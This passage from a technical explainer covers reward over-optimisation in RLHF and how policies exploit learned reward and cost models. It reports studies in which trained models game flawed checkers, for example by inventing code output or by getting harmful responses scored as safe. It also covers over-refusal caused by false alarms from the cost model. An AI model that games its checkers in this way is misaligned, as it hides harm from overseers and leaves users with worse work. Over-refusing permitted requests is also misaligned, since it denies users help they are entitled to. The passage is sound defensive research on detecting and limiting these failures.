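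Capping each score removes the heavy tail. With a ceiling of 5, the rare text in the first example can add at most a few hundredths to the average reward. A cap does little harm when large scores are mostly errors, but it distorts the objective when extreme values are real. An agent that trades shares, for example, would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if the penalty for losses were capped.

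### The chi-squared divergence

Another remedy is to change how the constraint measures distance. Cassidy Laidlaw and others propose the chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies*. It averages the squared ratio of the two models' probabilities:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))²] − 1

Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of the new probability to the original one, so it heavily penalises a policy for favouring responses that were originally rare. A policy that produces the one-in-a-million text in 1% of its responses has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 and a KL divergence of 0.08. In the heavy-tailed example, as t increases from 100 to 10,000, the chi-squared divergence also rises from 100 to 10,000, while the KL divergence falls.

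This measure also gives a guarantee about true quality. Let P be the learned reward and T the true quality, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses. Let c be their correlation on those responses, and assume it is positive. The part of P that T does not explain, P − cT, has a standard deviation of √(1 − c²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference model to the policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². It follows that

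E_π[T] ≥ (E_π[P] − √((1 − c²) χ²)) / c

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the learned reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, true quality has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or about 0.38. If χ² is 4 for the same rise in learned reward, the lower bound is about −0.38, so true quality may have fallen.

The guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the errors except finite variance, but it covers only policies close to the reference model. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a KL divergence of 10 nats implies a χ² above 22,000. At a correlation of 0.8, the bound then allows an error of about 89 standard deviations. χ² is also difficult to estimate this far from the reference model, because a few responses with huge probability ratios dominate the average. Limiting χ² also restricts excellent and false responses equally if the reference model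 rarely writes them.

Kwa and colleagues credit Laidlaw and others with showing that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective, and with proposing to compare the states that two policies reach instead. The theorem that Kwa and colleagues prove covers both kinds of KL divergence. The distinction matters little for text, because the final state contains the whole response.

### Ceilings on the reward

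A developer can also limit the learned reward instead of the distance. Moskovitz and colleagues use what they call proxy points as thresholds. A proxy point is the level of reward beyond which higher reward is associated with lower quality. In their 2023 experiments, they trained GPT-2 to write the next line of conversations from DailyDialog, a set of transcribed conversations.

The experiments used two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the generated line matches the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise. The stand-in for true quality was an average of six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for the diversity and length of the text.

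Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the quality score throughout. Quality rose and then fell in both cases. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of the two rewards, ignoring regions with little data. The surface's highest point gave the proxy points used as targets, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

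The joint targets differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated, so raising one changes how much of the other is useful. The joint targets gave better results in later training. The highest point came from the fitted surface, so no run had reached it.

**Using them.** The researchers compared several ways to build the targets into training. Two of them use the KL divergence as the objective, so that the policy moves only as far as the rewards require:

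| Method | Objective | Limit on each reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | At most its target | Stayed below the targets, but unstable and with lower quality |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | At least its target | High quality, although intent kept rising past its target |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Equal to its target | Hit both targets, with the highest quality at the end |
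| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the targets | None | Lower quality than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |

The equality constraint in ξ-PPO requires multipliers that can be negative. While a reward is below its target, its multiplier rises and training pushes the reward up. When the reward is above its target, the multiplier falls, and once it is negative, training pushes the reward back down. The function that bounds each weight therefore varies smoothly from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

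Ordinary PPO, with fixed reward weights and an adaptive KL penalty, also did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO. The comparison was reasonably fair in compute, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

They tested the targets by lowering and raising both by 10%. With lower targets, quality improved faster at first, because the policy met the targets sooner and could start reducing its divergence, but levelled off at a lower value. With higher targets, the policy never started optimising the KL objective and over-optimised the rewards. Leaving the targets at the proxy points gave the best final result.

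When PPO and ξ-PPO were trained for three times the 128,000 steps they had been tuned for, the quality of ξ-PPO was more stable. A fixed weight keeps pushing the reward up for as long as training lasts, so the best weight depends on the length of the run, but the best target does not.

**Searching during one run.** Finding the targets took ten runs before the final one, about 1.4 million steps in all. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried a search within a single run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no gradients:

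1. The search starts with three pairs of targets close to the rewards of the starting model.
2. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches the targets or uses up an eighth of the run, and the algorithm then measures quality.
3. The search replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the midpoint between the other two.
4. It moves further in that direction if the new pair does well, and draws the pairs closer together if it does badly.

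For example, if the worst pair is (0.42, 0.20) and the others are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), the midpoint of the others is (0.45, 0.19) and the new pair is (0.48, 0.18). The search reached a high quality score with less than a fifth of the steps, but some runs ended at a local peak. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the range of attainable targets was small, so the first three pairs may already have included a good one.

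Every version of this method requires measuring true quality, because the proxy point cannot be found from the reward alone. Moskovitz and colleagues could compute true quality automatically at any time. Someone training a chat assistant would need people to judge responses at many reward levels, and could use the same judgements to stop an ordinary run at its best checkpoint. Ceilings have a clearer advantage when there are several rewards, because the rewards reach their proxy points at different times and no single stopping time suits them all.

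The quality score also limits what the experiments show. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose the six metrics so that over-optimisation would occur for both rewards, not to model human preferences. The decline in the score was therefore partly a product of the design. The experiments show that the method can hold two rewards at chosen levels, and that this helps when quality actually peaks at those levels.

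Because a learned reward has no fixed zero, the developer also has to find the proxy point again after retraining the reward model.

With only one reward, a ceiling on it adds little in theory. The policy that meets a reward target with the smallest KL divergence is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/λ, where λ is the multiplier on the target. A reward target, a limit on KL and a fixed β therefore lead to the same family of policies, and differ only in which number the developer chooses directly. In practice, the three methods can behave differently because training may never reach the best policy.

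### The 2025 re-test

Dai, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with larger models and a single learned reward in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 30,000 examples for three proxy models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. To find the proxy point, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty and used the lowest proxy reward at which the gold reward had begun to fall. They then trained with ξ-PPO.

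The learned reward stayed near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Response lengths also varied more unpredictably than with any other method in the comparison. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned reward may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins.

Many policies have the same average reward, and some are much worse than others. The KL objective should select one of them, so continued changes at a constant reward suggest that training had not converged. The multiplier may be partly responsible. Dai, Chen and colleagues clipped it to between −1 and 1 because the original smooth limit responded too slowly in their short runs. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. Even so, this experiment is more relevant to RLHF than the other one, because its reward was a learned network rather than an automatic metric.

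### Staying close to the reward model's data

Dai, Chen and colleagues propose BSPO, which restricts the policy to text like the responses used to train the reward model. This is different from keeping the policy close to the reference model. The policy may be able to move far from the reference model while still writing text that the reward model can score reliably, or a small move may be enough to make the scores unreliable.

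BSPO adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the next token in the reward model's training responses. Training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it.
2. For each token, the second output gives the probability of that token after the preceding text.
3. If this probability is 0.0001 or less, the token counts as unsupported.
4. The critic learns a fixed low value, −15, for the text that follows an unsupported token, and learns from the reward in the usual way elsewhere.
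5. PPO updates the policy with advantages from this critic.

The policy thus learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while a response made only of supported tokens keeps its ordinary reward. BSPO can be seen as enforcing a constraint against unsupported tokens with a fixed penalty large enough to outweigh any reward. Dai, Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of BSPO improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

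They checked whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores. During ordinary PPO training, they compared the policy's responses with the starting model's and measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better. For one proxy, agreement was 75.9% when the responses contained only supported tokens and 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. For the other two proxies, the gaps were 9 and 16 percentage points. The share of responses containing unsupported tokens also grew during training.

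The token test only partly shows whether a response resembles the training data. Most tokens in a padded answer are common, and a policy can combine them into a response unlike anything in that data. Even among supported responses, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. BSPO does not correct such errors, and its theorem describes the policy with the highest learned reward, which may not have the highest true quality.

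BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward rose throughout training. Policies trained with KL penalties of different strengths improved steadily only near the reference model, while BSPO avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences. The gold reward therefore depended on the direction in which a policy moved from the reference model as well as how far it moved. This qualifies the 2022 finding that gold reward depended on KL divergence alone, since that study varied the penalty within only one training method.

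In a further test without a gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from a public preference dataset, and GPT-4o compared the trained policies with Alpaca-7B. A worst-case method, which uses the lowest score from several reward models, took part as well:

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
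| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Dai, Chen and colleagues call the drop under PPO severe, although it is only four percentage points. The continued rise under BSPO is stronger evidence, because the learned reward increased under all three methods.

Ensemble penalties address the same problem by training several reward models and lowering the reward for responses on which they disagree. The worst-case method uses the lowest score. Another method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. If four models score a response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4, the lowest score is 0.4, and the average minus the variance is 1.6 − 0.485, or about 1.1. Both methods reduce the reward for text that only some of the models overrate, but they don't help when all the models make the same mistake. Dai, Chen and colleagues used four models that differed only in their random seed, which makes shared mistakes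 likely. In the tests with a gold model, over-optimisation remained a problem for both methods, and the variance penalty let responses grow almost to the maximum length. An ensemble also multiplies the work of training and running the reward model, and lowers the reward for good responses when the models disagree about them.

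## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the cost model

Limits on drift and on the learned reward restrain a policy that exploits the reward model, but a learned cost model has errors too. A policy can meet the cost threshold by becoming safer or by finding harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, and the measured cost looks the same either way. The multiplier λ affects how much the policy gains from these errors.

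### Why a larger multiplier puts more pressure on the cost model

Write each learned score as a true value plus an error, r = r* + e_r and C = C* + e_C. When the cost model misses harm, e_C is negative. For a fixed λ, the best policy under a KL penalty is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp((r* − λC*) / β) × exp((e_r − λe_C) / β)

Without the last factor, this is the policy that accurate scores would produce at the same λ. The last factor depends only on the errors, so training favours responses for which e_r − λe_C is large. For example, if β is 1 and the cost model underestimates a harmful response's cost by 1, the error multiplies the response's weight by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 148 at λ = 5.

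Raising λ can still reduce real harm. As λ rises, the measured cost falls at a rate of Var(C)/β and the true cost at a rate of Cov(C, C*)/β, where the variance and covariance are over responses to the same prompt. The real share of the measured improvement is therefore Cov(C, C*)/Var(C). If the errors are unrelated to the true cost, this share equals

Var(C*) / (Var(C*) + Var(e_C))

If the true cost has a standard deviation of 2 and the cost model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, 80% of the improvement in predicted cost is real. Once training has removed most of the harm and the standard deviation of the true cost has fallen to 0.5, that share drops to 20%. The last steps towards a strict threshold then mostly select for the cost model's errors.

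### A harmful response that scores as safe

The earlier example had a refusal, a cautious answer and a full but harmful answer, with a threshold of 0.2. We can extend it by moving 0.001 of reference probability from the refusal to a fourth response, which has a learned reward of 8 and a learned cost of 0 but a true cost of 1.

| | Three responses, β = 1 | Four responses, β = 1 | Four responses, β = 2 |
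|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.50 | 0.32 | 1.46 |
| Measured cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True cost | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the fourth response | – | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Learned reward | 0.90 | 4.99 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

At β = 1, the fourth response takes more than half of the probability. It draws much of this from the harmful answer that the cost model does recognise, so the measured cost would be only 0.26 without a constraint. A small multiplier is enough to lower the measured cost to 0.20, but the true cost only falls from 0.77 to 0.76. If the cost model scored the fourth response correctly, the multiplier would have to be 2.61.

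The training log of this run would show a high reward, a satisfied constraint and a multiplier so low that safety seems to require giving up almost no reward. A low multiplier and a satisfied constraint can result from exploitation of the cost model or from a policy that is actually safe. If the fourth response were really harmless, every measured number in the table would be the same, so the developer needs evidence from outside the training loop to distinguish the two cases.

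A developer can still use the log to decide when to read the policy's responses. If the developer first estimates λ from 128 reference responses to this prompt, there is an 88% chance that the sample misses the fourth response, in which case the forecast will be about 1.5. If λ then settles far below its forecast while the reward and the KL divergence climb, the developer has good reason to read what the policy is writing.

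### How learned checkers fail

Cost models can respond to surface features instead of meaning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the cost model of Dai and colleagues reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" largely regardless of context. It can also miss harmful responses that avoid such words. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated feedback on its outputs is enough for a policy to learn to exploit this weakness.

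*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. A cost model could learn a similar shortcut, because refusals often begin with an apology. A response that apologised and then gave harmful instructions might score as safe.

There is little direct evidence on how cost models change during constrained training. Researchers have looked much more closely at checkers that reward correct answers. A checker accepting a wrong answer is comparable to a cost model passing a harmful response.

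Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, their models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. When the checker also accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models improved but levelled off early. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write code and invent its output.

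The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer gave a lower error rate at the start but a worse result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers mainly delayed learning.

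*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) used a task where a program can calculate the true reward. A model with 4 billion parameters had to name the features that explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. One flawed checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so naming nearly everything earned a high score. After training on this checker, the model's checker score was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

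Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each checker before training, on texts of known quality, to measure how often it preferred the worse of two texts and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. At the same rate of ranking errors, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. The direction of this effect is better established than its size. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, and the flawed checker did much less damage there, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the first.

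Real checkers also get worse when they judge answers from a stronger model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It warns that tests on a fixed set of outputs may therefore understate the problem. Nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning, and planted errors are the closest substitute so far.

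Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data from the starting model may not help. A network that cannot represent the true reward exactly must make errors on some responses. Training on the starting model's responses concentrates those errors on responses it rarely produces, which the new policy may come to produce often. In their two-dimensional toy task, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples fell quickly, and the true reward rose early and then fell.

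### Over-refusal

A cost model can also score harmless responses as harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives two examples from the cost model of Dai and colleagues. In the first, a user writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this isn't realistic without tools and suggests calling a locksmith. In the second, the response refuses to help someone get data out of government systems and calls the idea dangerous and unethical. The cost model classed both responses as unsafe, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70.

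In the original example with three responses, suppose that a keyword makes the cost model give the cautious answer a cost of 1. To keep the measured cost at 0.20, the multiplier has to rise from 1.50 to 2.91:

| Response | Probability with a correct cost model | Probability with the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Cautious answer | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Full but harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.13 |

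The model is safer than the threshold requires, but it now refuses most of the time. A high multiplier can therefore also be a sign of false alarms.

Wrongly penalised responses are harder to find in samples from the policy than wrongly passed ones, because training removes them while making wrongly passed responses more common. To find them, a developer has to ask harmless questions that contain alarming words and count the refusals. The public benchmark XSTest contains such questions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on it for its own cost model, which learned from safety labels alone. However, the paper's labelling rule counts any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. A policy trained on that rule may still refuse legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security.

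A second constraint can limit refusals, but it needs a scorer, which may also be wrong. Han found that one such scorer overstated the refusal rate.

### When the audit itself misleads

A developer might audit the cost model by checking whether good responses score better than bad ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores better than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting one half. If a good response must be both harmless and useful, this audit can fail because the policy has improved.

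Bad responses that are harmless but useless lower the AUC of even a perfect harm detector. The detector gives them the same score as good responses, so each such comparison is a tie. If q is the share of bad responses that are harmless, the detector's AUC is 1 − q/2. Early in training q might be 0.4, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Once the policy has almost stopped producing harmful responses, q might be 0.98, and the same detector's AUC is 0.51, barely better than guessing.

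Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found this pattern in practice. They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and box its answers, as the task required. The share of boxed answers rose from 42% to 98%. The format checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the checker still distinguished boxed from unboxed answers almost perfectly.

The audit can also favour a worse checker. On short texts labelled for emotion, Cieślak and Łubiński compared a detector of annoyance with one that mixed in a signal about gratitude. The mixed detector recognised annoyance less well, with an AUC of 0.57 against 0.68 for the annoyance detector. But success in this test depended on both emotions, so the mixed detector scored higher in the audit, at 0.68 against 0.44. A developer who picked cost models this way could end up with one that measures general quality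 and misses harm.

Acting on the audit does further damage. In another experiment, small checkers judged whether programs for processing heart signals stayed within limits on time and memory. The checkers did this perfectly at first. Cieślak and Łubiński then retrained them on the improved policy's outputs in three ways:

| Retraining data | AUC on the starting policies' outputs, over four set-ups |
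|---|---|
| New outputs, labelled for overall success | 0.52 to 0.91 |
| New outputs, labelled for the limits alone | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| The same, plus an equal number of old outputs | 1.00 |

Checkers trained on labels for overall success learned the wrong task, and using them to select programs raised violations of the limits by one to six percentage points. Checkers trained on the correct labels mostly worked, but failed in one set-up where the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from. Adding old failures to the training data fixed this.

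The mixture formula is exact, so the warning about audits applies to checkers of any size. The evidence on retraining is more limited, because Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a checker the size of a language model or use a retrained one in reinforcement learning. Still, the remedy takes little effort. A developer can audit the cost model against labels for harm alone and keep harmful responses from earlier policies in both the audit set and the training data.

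### Testing the defences

The four-response example gives a rough idea of what each defence can do. All rows use β = 1 unless stated:

| Change | Multiplier | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Threshold of 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Average of four cost models, one of which scores the fourth response as 1 | 1.93 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Highest score from the same four models | 2.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
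| β = 2 | 1.46 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Learned reward capped at 3 | 1.49 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Cost model retrained to score the fourth response correctly | 2.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

#### Fresh labels on current outputs

Fresh labels correct the cost model's mistake itself, and the mistake is easy to find once the policy exploits it. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference model has a 37% chance of containing no example of the fourth response, whereas ten responses from the trained policy almost certainly contain several.

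Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach on reward models. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and ran PPO again. A larger reward model labelled the comparisons and served as the gold reward. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level at high KL divergences. After four rounds it stayed positive, but the gains faded after the third round and some over-optimisation remained.

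Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data, so the result does not show that old labels help beyond adding data. Training on only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still did much better than a single round, which suggests that fresh labels help.

The choice of responses to label also matters for a cost model. In the annoyance task of Cieślak and Łubiński, a detector trained with only eight annoyed texts had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.550, and adding 80 annoyed texts raised it to 0.606. If only 2% of a policy's responses are harmful, finding 50 of them at random takes about 2,500 labels, so it makes sense to label suspicious responses first and add known failures from earlier rounds. Dai and colleagues similarly red-teamed between their three rounds.

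Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy would write. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, their method's summaries were preferred to the reference summaries 74% of the time, against 63% for ordinary PPO. However, to keep the weights stable, they raised each one to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the old comparisons counted almost equally.

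Much of the gain seems to come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, while the full method reached 69% with two stages and 72% with three. Reweighting also cannot supply labels for kinds of responses that have none.

Training can also use a few true labels directly. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a correct one on some steps. Doing this once every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the run that had collapsed needed a correct check every second step. In most cases the models kept the trick that exploited the flawed checker and combined it with correct answers.

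#### An independent cost model for evaluation

A separate cost model can score far more responses than people can label. It should use different training data and a different base network, because models that share these tend to make the same mistakes. Many published results lack this check. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, plot the safety of their test responses using scores from the cost model they had trained for the method.

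The second model is most useful for finding disagreements with the first. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* treats outputs that a loose checker accepts but a stricter one rejects as candidate exploits. People can label those outputs first.

The evaluation model has to stay out of the training loop. If the developer uses its scores to adjust λ or choose among many checkpoints, they start to select for the evaluation model's errors as well. A single summary score can also hide an exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access-control policies, the one that had learned to name almost every feature got the highest combined score, although it tied for the lowest precision.

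#### A margin for model error

A lower threshold works when the cost model is wrong by about the same amount everywhere. If every score is 0.1 too low, lowering the threshold by 0.1 corrects the error exactly.

Lowering the threshold works badly when the cost model's error is confined to a few responses that the policy can choose. In the example, halving the threshold lowers the true cost only from 0.76 to 0.72. Even as the threshold approaches zero, the true cost stays at 0.69, because the policy uses the exploit more often in place of the harmful answer it can no longer give. The margins used in confidence tests have the same weakness.

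#### Costs that include uncertainty

Ensemble penalties work for costs as they do for rewards, except that the cautious choice is the highest score instead of the lowest. In the example, taking the highest of the four scores removes the exploit if just one model detects the harm, while taking the average helps much less.

Evidence on combining reward models is mixed. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did no better than using the newest model. With 160 million parameters each, using either the average or the lowest score improved results substantially and came close to training one model on all the data. With several cost models, taking the highest cost score also keeps every false alarm that any of them raises, so this defence needs a check on refusals.

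#### A tighter KL limit

Doubling β cuts the true cost in the example from 0.76 to 0.24. In the version without the exploit, it lowers the expected reward modestly, from 0.90 to 0.80.

But this protection depends on how far the reward model overrates the response. With a learned reward of 16 instead of 8, the exploit dominates again at β = 2. The multiplier drops to zero and the measured cost is only 0.12, but the true cost is 0.78. Capping the learned reward also helps, because a rare response uses up little divergence. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning β improved PPO, but less than their staged method did.

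### What to log and when to stop

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring the KL divergence, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the examples with extreme rewards. It also warns that high accuracy overall can hide consistent failure on one group of prompts. Constrained training needs some further measurements:

| What to log | Warning sign |
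|---|---|
| Multiplier, next to its forecast from reference responses | Far below the forecast suggests missed harm, and far above it suggests false alarms |
| Measured cost and human-labelled cost on the same responses | The gap between them grows |
| Share of passed responses that people label harmful | It rises above its level at the start |
| Share of responses on which two cost models disagree | It rises while the measured cost stays flat |
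| Refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words | They rise together with the multiplier |
| Common phrases and formats in the highest-scoring responses | One pattern spreads quickly |

Length alone is a poor substitute for the last row. In the runs of Arunkumar and colleagues, the model's explanations became shorter while the number of features it named rose from about five or six to eight.

People should label a random sample of responses, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true cost, and separately label the responses with the highest r − λC, where exploits are most likely to appear. The developer should set the stopping rule before training. For example, every ten steps, people might label 100 responses that the cost model passed. If 5% of passed responses were harmful at the start, the developer could pause the run when a batch contains ten or more harmful ones. A batch would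 trigger a pause about 3% of the time if the rate were still 5%, and about 94% of the time if it had risen to 15%.

An 80-step run has eight such checks, with a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer should therefore label more responses after an alarm before ending the run. If the new labels confirm the problem, the developer needs to retrain the cost model, because a lower threshold or a higher λ will not fix the problem.

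The developer should then restore the policy to a version from before the exploit. When Wolf and colleagues kept training policies that had already over-optimised, the policies often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original model in each round was most reliable. This discards the progress of earlier rounds, so a developer who stops early and keeps regular checkpoints loses less.
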